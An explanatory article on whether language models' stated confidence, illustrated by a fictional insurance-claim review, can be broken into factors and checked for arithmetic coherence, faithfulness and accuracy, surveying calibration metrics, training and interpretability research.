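# Can a language model's stated confidence be broken into factors and checked?

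## What does it mean to break a stated confidence into factors?

A language model's stated confidence is the number it gives, such as 80%, when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called this "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, and later papers mostly call it verbalized or verbal confidence. A user can also ask what the 80% is based on. Any answer to that question is a breakdown, whether it comes as probabilities, weights, ratings or sentences, and each of its parts is a factor.

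A user can get the number by asking for it in the prompt, the text given to the model. One template in *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asks for a best guess and a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the guess is right. Another asks for the answer first and the probability in a second turn. Some researchers use words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", where "Likely" means a probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

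### An insurance claim

For example, an insurer might use a language model to review claims. A cyclist reports a collision and asks for £900 to cover repairs. The file holds her account of the accident, four photographs, a repair shop's invoice and her policy. The insurer's prompt ends: "Is this claim valid? Answer yes or no, and give the probability (0 to 100%) that your answer is right." The model writes "Yes, 80%". When the insurer asks for the factors behind the 80%, the model lists three: whether the invoice is genuine, whether the photographs fit the cyclist's account, and whether she reported the accident in time.

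The case is fictional, but *Conference LLMs for Bicycle Insurance Claims* examines whether language models can judge the validity of such claims from the policy wording and the claimant's description. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) calls human review critical for complex, high-stakes decisions. So a reviewer receives the 80% and has to decide whether to pay.

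### What the 80% means

The outcome of this one claim can't show that 80% was the wrong number, because 80% allows for the claim being valid or invalid. Checking the number takes many claims. If the reviewer collects 100 claims that the model marked as valid with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be valid. This agreement between stated confidence and frequency is called calibration. If only 60 are valid, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. To summarize calibration over all levels, researchers often sort answers into bins by stated confidence and measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

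Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell valid claims from invalid ones. Suppose 80% of an insurer's claims are valid. A model that writes "Yes, 80%" on every file would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify the invalid claims. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a constant predictor of this kind to argue that calibration is not enough. They also point out that calibration depends on the set of questions. Suppose 100 claims are each given 80%, and 48 of the 50 small claims are valid but only 32 of the 50 large ones are. The model is calibrated across all 100 claims, but its confidence is 16 points too high for the large claims, which involve the most money.

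The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model answered "yes" on four claims, two valid ones at 90% and 80% confidence and two invalid ones at 85% and 60%. The valid claim has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of a valid and an invalid claim, so AUROC is 0.75.

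The stated 80% is also easy to confuse with a token probability. At every step, the model's output layer gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The token "Yes" may get 0.97 even though the model goes on to write 80%. The two figures can differ because 0.97 is the probability of the next token, while 80% is the model's stated confidence that the claim is true. Lin and colleagues note that when an answer has many paraphrases, each may have a low token probability. If the model were free to word its verdict, "valid" might get 0.4, "legitimate" 0.3 and "payable" 0.25, even though all three express the same verdict and their probabilities add up to 0.95.

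### Why ask for the parts

Suppose the model is well calibrated and discriminates well. Its 80% confidence then gives the reviewer good reason to think that about one in five claims like this one is bad. But she can't tell from the 80% whether the doubt comes from the invoice, which she could check by phoning the repair shop, or from the reporting deadline, which she should check in the policy.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* that a statement such as "I am 73% confident" is hard for people who check news claims to put in context, and leaves them unable to resolve the disagreement in the evidence that caused the doubt. Cresswell (2025) argues more generally in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that explanations let people compare a model's reasoning with their own expertise when they accept or reject its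 output, and that anyone who wants to understand a model's limits should be able to explain why it is more uncertain on some inputs than on others.

Breaking a confidence into factors also helps the person affected by the decision. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a loan application and calls for a decision process that people can verify, audit and contest. A cyclist whose claim fails can't argue with a bare percentage, but she can dispute "the invoice is probably not genuine", for instance by producing the card receipt.

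All of this assumes that the factors have definite meanings and are related to the stated confidence. Either assumption could be wrong, and what a factor means depends on which kind of breakdown the model has given.

### Four kinds of breakdown

The most explicit kind consists of component probabilities and a rule that combines them. Let the model give a 90% probability that the invoice is genuine, an 88% probability that the claim is valid if the invoice is genuine, and an 8% probability that it is valid if the invoice is not (a shop can doctor a bill without the customer's knowledge). The rule here is the law of total probability, which weights each conditional probability by the chance of its condition:

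0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.792 + 0.008 = 0.80

The rule for combining factors depends on how they relate to the claim. If the policy made the claim valid only when the invoice is genuine, the photographs fit and the report came in time, the model would have to multiply. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.94 again give about 0.80, provided that the 0.95 is conditional on a genuine invoice and the 0.94 is conditional on a genuine invoice and photographs that fit. Separate factors also make the confidence easier to update. A reviewer who has phoned the shop and confirmed the invoice can drop the forged-invoice branch from the earlier calculation and move from 80% to 88%.

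Weights and contributions express how much each factor counts. *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studies choices such as which of two flats to buy. Every attribute has a weight between −100 and +100, and an option's score is the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by its weight. A weight in this sense applies across many decisions, while a contribution is what the factor added in one of them. Invoices may have a large weight in the insurer's model and still contribute almost nothing on a file where the invoice is half illegible.

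Adding up contributions to a probability in percentage points can give a total above 100%, so researchers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 20% is −1.39. For the cyclist's claim, the model might start from 0.4, which corresponds to 60%, then add 0.9 for the invoice and 0.5 for the photographs, and subtract 0.4 because she waited nine days to report the accident. The total is 1.4, or 80%. A list like "invoice 50%, photographs 30%, deadline 20%" gives only each factor's share of importance. Those shares sum to 100% whatever the stated confidence is, so nobody can calculate the 80% from them.

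With separate ratings, the model scores several qualities individually. In *Beyond Confidence* by Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), the model does a task, then rates it from 1 to 10 on effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, esteem, goal relevance and confidence. Confidence always comes last so that it can't influence the other ratings. The insurer's model might write 7 for effort and 6 for ability. An insurer could also ask for ratings of the evidence, say 9 for the invoice and 5 for the photographs. To turn either kind of rating into a probability, the insurer would have to fit a formula to past claims whose outcomes are known.

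The last kind of breakdown is reasons in prose, which a model will usually give if the user asks "why 80%?". It might answer, "The invoice names a registered shop and its prices look normal, but it lists a new fork, and none of the photographs shows damage to the fork." Sun and colleagues set out to generate explanations of this type, which identify the passages that agree or conflict and describe how these affect the model's uncertainty. This may well be the most useful breakdown for the reviewer, since it directs her to the fork. It is also the loosest, because she can't tell from the sentence how much the fork lowered the number.

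Real replies mix these kinds of number, often without labeling them. "Invoice: 90%" could mean the probability that the invoice is genuine, its weight in the decision, or a rating of its quality. A reviewer who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion even if the number is correct.

### Three checks

The arithmetic check tests whether the parts combine to give the stated confidence, and it needs no knowledge of the world. Suppose the model states 80% but, when the insurer asks separately, gives only a 70% probability that the invoice is genuine, with the conditional probabilities as before. The parts then give 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.64. The residual is the gap between the stated 80% and the computed 64%, which is 16 percentage points, or about 0.8 in log-odds. A model is coherent if its probabilities agree with each other under the rules of probability.

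Researchers often report residuals in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) notes that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much on this scale as one from 33% to 50%. He also asks for every probability in a separate conversation, so that the model can't see its other answers. If a model writes the total and the parts in a single reply, it can choose parts that fit, which makes a residual of zero easy to get. The arithmetic check doesn't apply to ratings or prose unless someone supplies a rule.

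Did the parts move the number? This is the check of faithfulness, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. She separates it from plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks coherent and convincing to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach a goal. The fork sentence is highly plausible. Whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the model, and nobody can read that off the sentence. (The word has a rival use. Matta and colleagues call a confidence score faithful if it stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer.)

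A common way to test faithfulness is to change the input and see how the output changes. The insurer replaces the invoice with a crude forgery, leaves the rest of the file alone and asks again. If the stated confidence drops to 20%, the invoice affects the number. If it stays at 80%, the invoice had no visible effect, even though it was listed as a factor. Some breakdowns also imply how large the change should be. If the invoice contributes 0.9, removing it should lower the log-odds from 1.4 to 0.5, and the stated confidence from 80% to about 62%. As Sun stresses, such tests are proxies, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and compare the results with it. Editing the input can also remove useful context along with the factor being tested.

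If the model writes "80%" before listing its factors, the list can't have produced the number. At best, the same features of the file produced both.

The accuracy check tests whether the number and its parts match the world. To run it, someone has to find out whether the claims were valid and the invoices were genuine. The tests of calibration and discrimination described above apply to both the 80% and the 90% for the invoice.

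A breakdown can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. The component probabilities that gave exactly 0.80 are arithmetically correct. But if the insurer swaps in the forged invoice and the model still writes 80%, because its number actually depends on the size of the claim, the breakdown is unfaithful. Suppose instead that the forgery does lower the number, but the original invoice was also a forgery, only a better one. Then the model did rely on the invoice and described that reliance faithfully, but the insurer pays £900 for repairs that never took place.

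Errors in the factors are hardest to notice when the total is right. Suppose that, over many files like this one, 80% of the invoices are genuine, compared with the model's estimate of 90%, and 98% of the claims with genuine invoices are valid, compared with its estimate of 88%. Its estimate that 8% of claims with forged invoices are valid is correct. The true rate of valid claims is then 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.80, which matches the model's total because the two errors cancel. They don't mislead a reviewer who uses only the total. But if she phones the shop, confirms that the invoice is genuine and updates to 88%, following the breakdown, she ends up ten points below the true rate of 98%.

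## How reliable is the stated number?

An insurer should check how reliable a model's stated 80% is before testing the factors behind it. Researchers have checked stated confidence on many thousands of questions and found that it ranges from very reliable to useless, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the model gives a verdict on ten claims. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% on the other five and gets two right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap across the claims, is 0.15.

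The Brier score works on single answers instead of groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90%, a right answer costs 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten answers together cost

4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25

so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that always writes 50% gets 0.25.

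If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first part depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so a model gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't proper, since a model can reach a perfect ECE with numbers that carry no information about which answers are right. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured an ECE of 0.050 for one confidence signal with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

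### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score divides into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over the answers. Lower is better, despite the name, and here it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy of 60%, and higher is better. The groups are at 80% and 40%, so resolution is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before.

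A second model that writes 60% on all ten claims, with the same six verdicts right, makes a useful comparison:

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The constant model has a perfect ECE and the worse Brier score, because its resolution is zero.

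The three terms describe all ten answers together and don't explain any single number. The wrong verdict at 90% has a squared error of 0.81, but reliability, like calibration in general, is defined only for a group of answers. The formula doesn't include the invoice or the photographs, so a reviewer can't use it to learn why the model wrote 90% on that file.

Ghosh and colleagues found the table's pattern in real data. They tested Qwen2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, which the models gave in words and the researchers converted to calibrated probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but its resolution was only half as high (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The converted probabilities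 stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, so their calibration error was low, but they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Early findings

The first results were encouraging. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that training can teach a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that chat models could do this without extra training, and that the numbers they wrote could be better calibrated than probabilities estimated from their output. Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in 2024. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that the broad evaluations from 2024 found systematic overconfidence, large effects of the prompt, and no way of asking that was always best.

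### Small open models in 2026

Small models still fit that description. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested freely downloadable models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that run on a single graphics card. They asked each question in five differently worded prompts and asked for the model's confidence in a follow-up. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the token probability of the same answers, so the stated number left out much of the uncertainty in the token probabilities.

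The same models did far better on easier tests, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. On these tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. Some replies, however, contained no readable number. With one paraphrase of the film-review prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence on 0.2% of the items. An average over only the readable replies would hide these failures.

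### Frontier models in 2026

The best commercial models do much better than this on general questions, but commercial models vary widely. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions had answers the models had no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing this way would, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

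On trivia, Meyer and colleagues got strong results in September 2026 by asking for a number along with the answer. DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.03, and Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.05. Each AUROC rests on only eight or nine wrong answers out of 99 questions. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and found that the benchmark had marked several right answers wrong, which would have looked like overconfidence. Correcting the labels raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 91%.

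Work with documents is closer to the insurer's task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six companies' leading models 41 questions about a synthetic set of finance and insurance files, running each question three times. With only the relevant files present, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, and got 83% of them right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range, averaging 94.5, and got 95% of those right. When Sánchez added irrelevant files, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that range was 17 points for GPT-5.6-sol and about 5 for Fable 5. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, since the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". The difference between the two models is harder to attribute to the grader,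 though 41 questions is a small sample.

The largest errors came on problems at the limit of what a model can do. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After an audit, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

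The Brier score was 0.351, worse than writing 50% on every conjecture. The solution rates that Khaitan and colleagues give for each confidence band split this score into about 0.27 for reliability, 0.01 for resolution and 0.09 for uncertainty, so miscalibration accounts for about three-quarters of it. The stated probabilities still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of 75% or more (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician could use the numbers to decide which conjectures to try first but shouldn't expect to succeed 62% of the time.

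In these studies, stated confidence seems to vary much less than accuracy. A model that usually states a confidence between 90% and 99% looks well calibrated on trivia it nearly always gets right and badly overconfident on hard questions. This would explain why the small models looked reasonably calibrated on film reviews and terribly calibrated on MMLU-Pro.

### Numbers that barely vary

In an extreme case, from a study of essay marking, the models' stated confidence varied little. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark psychology assignments from three British universities and give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each mark. They ran 153 assignments through 27 versions of the prompt, about 4,100 calls per model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a confidence of 62 on 56% of its calls, Gemini 3 Flash gave 85 on 47%,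 and GPT-5.4 gave 78 on 39%. The standard deviations of the confidence scores were between 3 and 5.4 points.

A mark isn't simply right or wrong, so the confidence ratings can't be tested for calibration in the usual way. They should at least be lower the further a mark is from the human one, but they weren't. The correlation between confidence and error was zero for Claude and slightly positive for the other two, so for those two higher confidence went with larger errors. Corsi and colleagues dropped the ratings from their analysis.

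*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports much the same for models from seven providers that scored texts on thirteen qualities. The models gave a confidence of exactly 0.80 for about 30% of all scores, and between 0.70 and 0.95 for more than four-fifths. A model's confidence was almost unrelated to how far its score lay from the average of the seven. A useful confidence would probably have shown some connection, even though a score can agree with the other models and still be wrong.

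Even when the stated number is informative, it is awkward to use if the model gives only a few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values across a set of film reviews and gave exactly 95% for more than half of them. If a company sent the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence to a person, the model's accuracy on the rest would be 97.9%. To reach 98%, the company would have to send 39.7%, because there is no threshold in between.

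Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer values from the token probabilities of the digits. If the model writes 95% but its first digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, the tens digit contributes 87 instead of 90. If the second digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the units digit contributes 4 instead of 5, and the confidence becomes 91%. With this method, sending 28.1% of the reviews to a person was enough to reach 98% accuracy. Calibration hardly changed, with ECE at 0.234 instead of 0.235 over four datasets. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

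### Wording, scale and the choice of comparison

A stated number also depends on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the probability of being wrong. The average change was 4 to 8 points, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%. An insurer that automatically pays claims when the stated confidence is above 80% would have treated those cases differently because of the wording alone.

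Ghosh and colleagues found that changing the type of reply had a much larger effect on the small models they tested. They asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the three were 0.25 at most, and one was slightly negative. On the numerical scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

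In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found most confidence methods robust to changes in the prompt. However, they measured robustness by the spread of scores across equivalent prompts, so a method that gives nearly the same number every time passes easily. They therefore added a test of sensitivity, which measures whether confidence changes when the answer changes in meaning, and most of the methods did poorly on it.

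In their simulation, each question has a difficulty, and the confidence is the chance that a typical answer to that question is right, regardless of the answer actually given. This confidence still gets a near-perfect ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. For the insurer, a confidence like this would be lower on complicated claims than on simple ones, but for any one claim it would be the same whether the model answered "valid" or "invalid".

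Whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts correctness can also depend on the text that precedes the answer when token probability is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and varied only this text, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only the clear cases. Earlier papers measured token probability in different places, which may partly explain why they disagree about which signal is better.

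Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. Stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes.

### Training with a Brier-score reward

One remedy changes the model. Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which shifts a model toward replies that earn a higher reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and confidence doesn't count. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier cost from this reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

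reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence.

During training, the model generates reasoning about a question, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number, in that order. A program compares the answer with the correct one and calculates the reward. At 80% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. The training algorithm makes replies with higher rewards more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions.

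A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but earns exactly 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average if the model states p honestly. This is never below 0 and grows with p, so the best policy is to give the most probable answer with its true probability. Not every proper score has this effect. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

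Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the usual reward, ECE was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50, so the stated number was no better than chance at finding errors. With RLCR, ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six datasets not used in training, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, compared with 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 for the original model. Part of the gain therefore carried over, but an average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large. An insurer would want to test such a model on its own past claims before relying on the number.

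### Normalizing against rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, leave the model as it is and question it several times. They argue that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt presents. It might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, uses the excess to correct the number:

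1. The model answers the question, here with "1980".
2. It generates distractors, which are rival answers such as 1990 and 1985.
3. In separate prompts, it gives its confidence in each. Suppose these are 60% for 1980, 60% for 1990 and 40% for 1985.
4. A smaller language model checks that the answers really compete. A distractor that repeats another one, or that doesn't contradict the original answer, gets less weight. Here all of them count in full.
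5. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the total, 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.375. A total below 1 leaves the number unchanged.
6. The model answers the question five more times. If two of the five answers are "1980", the agreement is 0.40, and the final confidence is the average of 0.375 and 0.40, about 39%.

The prompts must be separate, as in the arithmetic check, because a model that saw all the rival answers at once could adjust its numbers to add up to 100%.

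Most published tests replace the written number with the token probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer. With that substitution, DINCO lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879 for Qwen3-8B on trivia. The results with written numbers are weaker. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, DINCO had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.161 compared with 0.220) but also a lower AUROC (0.605 compared with 0.750). A user who can see only the written number would get better calibration from DINCO but would find more of the errors by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers.

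The insurer could use a simple form of this idea by asking the model, in separate conversations, how confident it is in "valid" and in the one obvious rival verdict, "invalid". If the model gives 80% to the first and 70% to the second, dividing each by the total lowers the 80% to 53%. The reviewer also learns that the model will endorse either verdict, which the 80% alone didn't show.

### What is left for a breakdown to explain

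A breakdown of a stated confidence should explain why it is 80% on one file and 60% on another. If the model writes about 80% on nearly every file, there is almost no difference to explain. In the essay study, more than half of Claude's confidence ratings were 62, on good and bad essays alike. A model could easily list different strengths and weaknesses for each essay, but those lists couldn't explain a number that stayed the same.

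A breakdown is also harder to check if the stated number hardly responds to anything. Swapping in a forged invoice then can't reveal much about the invoice's role. Estimating each factor's weight from many decisions is difficult too, because it requires confidence to vary along with the factors.

The arithmetic check is too easy to pass when a model gives close to 100% to a claim and to each of its parts, because the product of the parts then matches the total (1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0). Matta and colleagues found that confidence scores of this kind broke one rule of coherence on only 4.9% of questions. The rule is that confidence shouldn't fall when the prompt supplies part of the answer. A different estimator, which was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, broke it on 31%.

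The list of factors may still be useful when the number isn't. The reviewer would check the photographs because of the model's remark about the undamaged fork, whatever the stated confidence was. But she should treat the remark as a lead about the claim, not as the reason the model said 80%.

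## What inside the model produces the number?

When a reviewer asks "why 80%?", the model writes a new explanation, which may have little to do with the computation that produced the 80%. Researchers can study that computation in open models, whose internal values anyone can read and change. Most of their experiments use trivia and exam questions with short answers, which are much simpler than an insurance file.

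### Probes, steering and patching

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A mechanism called attention lets a token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones. So the activations at the last word of the cyclist's invoice can reflect the policy and the invoice, but not a question that follows them.

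A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from a weighted sum of a model's activations. A researcher might collect the activations from 3,000 answers, along with the confidence the model stated for each, and fit the weights so that the sum comes close to the stated confidence. If the formula also works on answers left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about confidence, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably detect that a claim involves a bicycle even if that detail had no effect on the model's verdict.

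To find out what the model uses to produce the number, researchers change its activations and watch the output. In steering, they average the activations for answers with high stated confidence and subtract the average for answers with low stated confidence. They add the resulting direction to the activations while the model processes a new question. If the stated confidence rises, the direction affects it. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they could run the cyclist's claim with the verdict scrambled, copy in one token's activations from the intact run, and check whether the stated confidence returns to 80%.

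### Confidence stored before anyone asks for it

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to find out when a model computes its confidence. The model might compute it on request, by looking back at the question and answer, or compute it while answering, then store it and retrieve it later. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and the text "Confidence:". At the line break, the model hasn't yet processed the request for a rating.

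Steering at the line break still changed the rating, but steering at the next token had no effect. The effect at the line break peaked in layers 21 to 25 of 62, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. One would expect this order if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

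The line break might have been storing the answer instead of the model's confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. Giving a high-confidence question the activations from a low-confidence one lowered its rating, although its text hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions didn't lower the rating in this way.

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings with a short prompt but had no effect with a long one, perhaps because the information could travel through the instruction tokens. The experiments show that the model uses a stored confidence, but they don't rule out other sources. Kumaran and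 colleagues call retrieval the dominant pathway and allow that there may be others.

The results were much the same in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, patching and swapping also worked at the line break. Overwriting the line break's activations with averages had no effect in this model, probably because the reasoning also carried information about confidence.

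If the insurer's model works like this, it may already have stored a confidence by the time it finishes writing "Yes". Even factors listed between the verdict and the number may then come too late to affect the number. To influence the stored confidence, they would have to come before the verdict.

### How much token probability explains

The stored value might simply summarize token probabilities. In that case, if the model gave "Yes" a high probability, it would later write a high number. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with variance partitioning, which divides the variation in a quantity among possible sources.

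The measure is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a formula can predict for answers it wasn't fitted on. The method has three steps:

1. Predict the ratings from token probabilities alone and record R².
2. Predict them from token probabilities and activations together.
3. Subtract the first R² from the second. The difference is what the activations add.

The researchers summarized the token probabilities of each answer in six ways, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.10). Adding the activations at the line break raised R² by 0.38, to about 0.48.

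The other 52 points aren't necessarily random. In another analysis, which fitted the probe with a different setting, the line-break activations alone explained about 75% of the variation. But some of the variation depends on the prompt. When the model rated the same answers under two prompt layouts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variation in the other.

Like the split of the Brier score, variance partitioning describes many answers at once and can't explain an individual 80% rating. It also doesn't show what the extra 38 points consist of. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that they reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but the calculation would give the same result if the activations contained anything else that affects the rating, such as a tendency to give high numbers on history questions.

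### Correctness or commitment

If the extra part is an evaluation of the answer, it should help predict whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models in two stages. First, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence, without being told what comes next. Then it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or abstains by saying "I don't know". Each rating can then be compared with whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

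Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token probability had almost no such gap.

The gap alone proves little, because a genuine estimate of correctness would produce one too. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and it abstains whenever the rating is below 75%. The rating then predicts whether the model abstains with an AUROC of 1. It can't predict correctness that well, because only seven in ten of the answers rated 70% are right.

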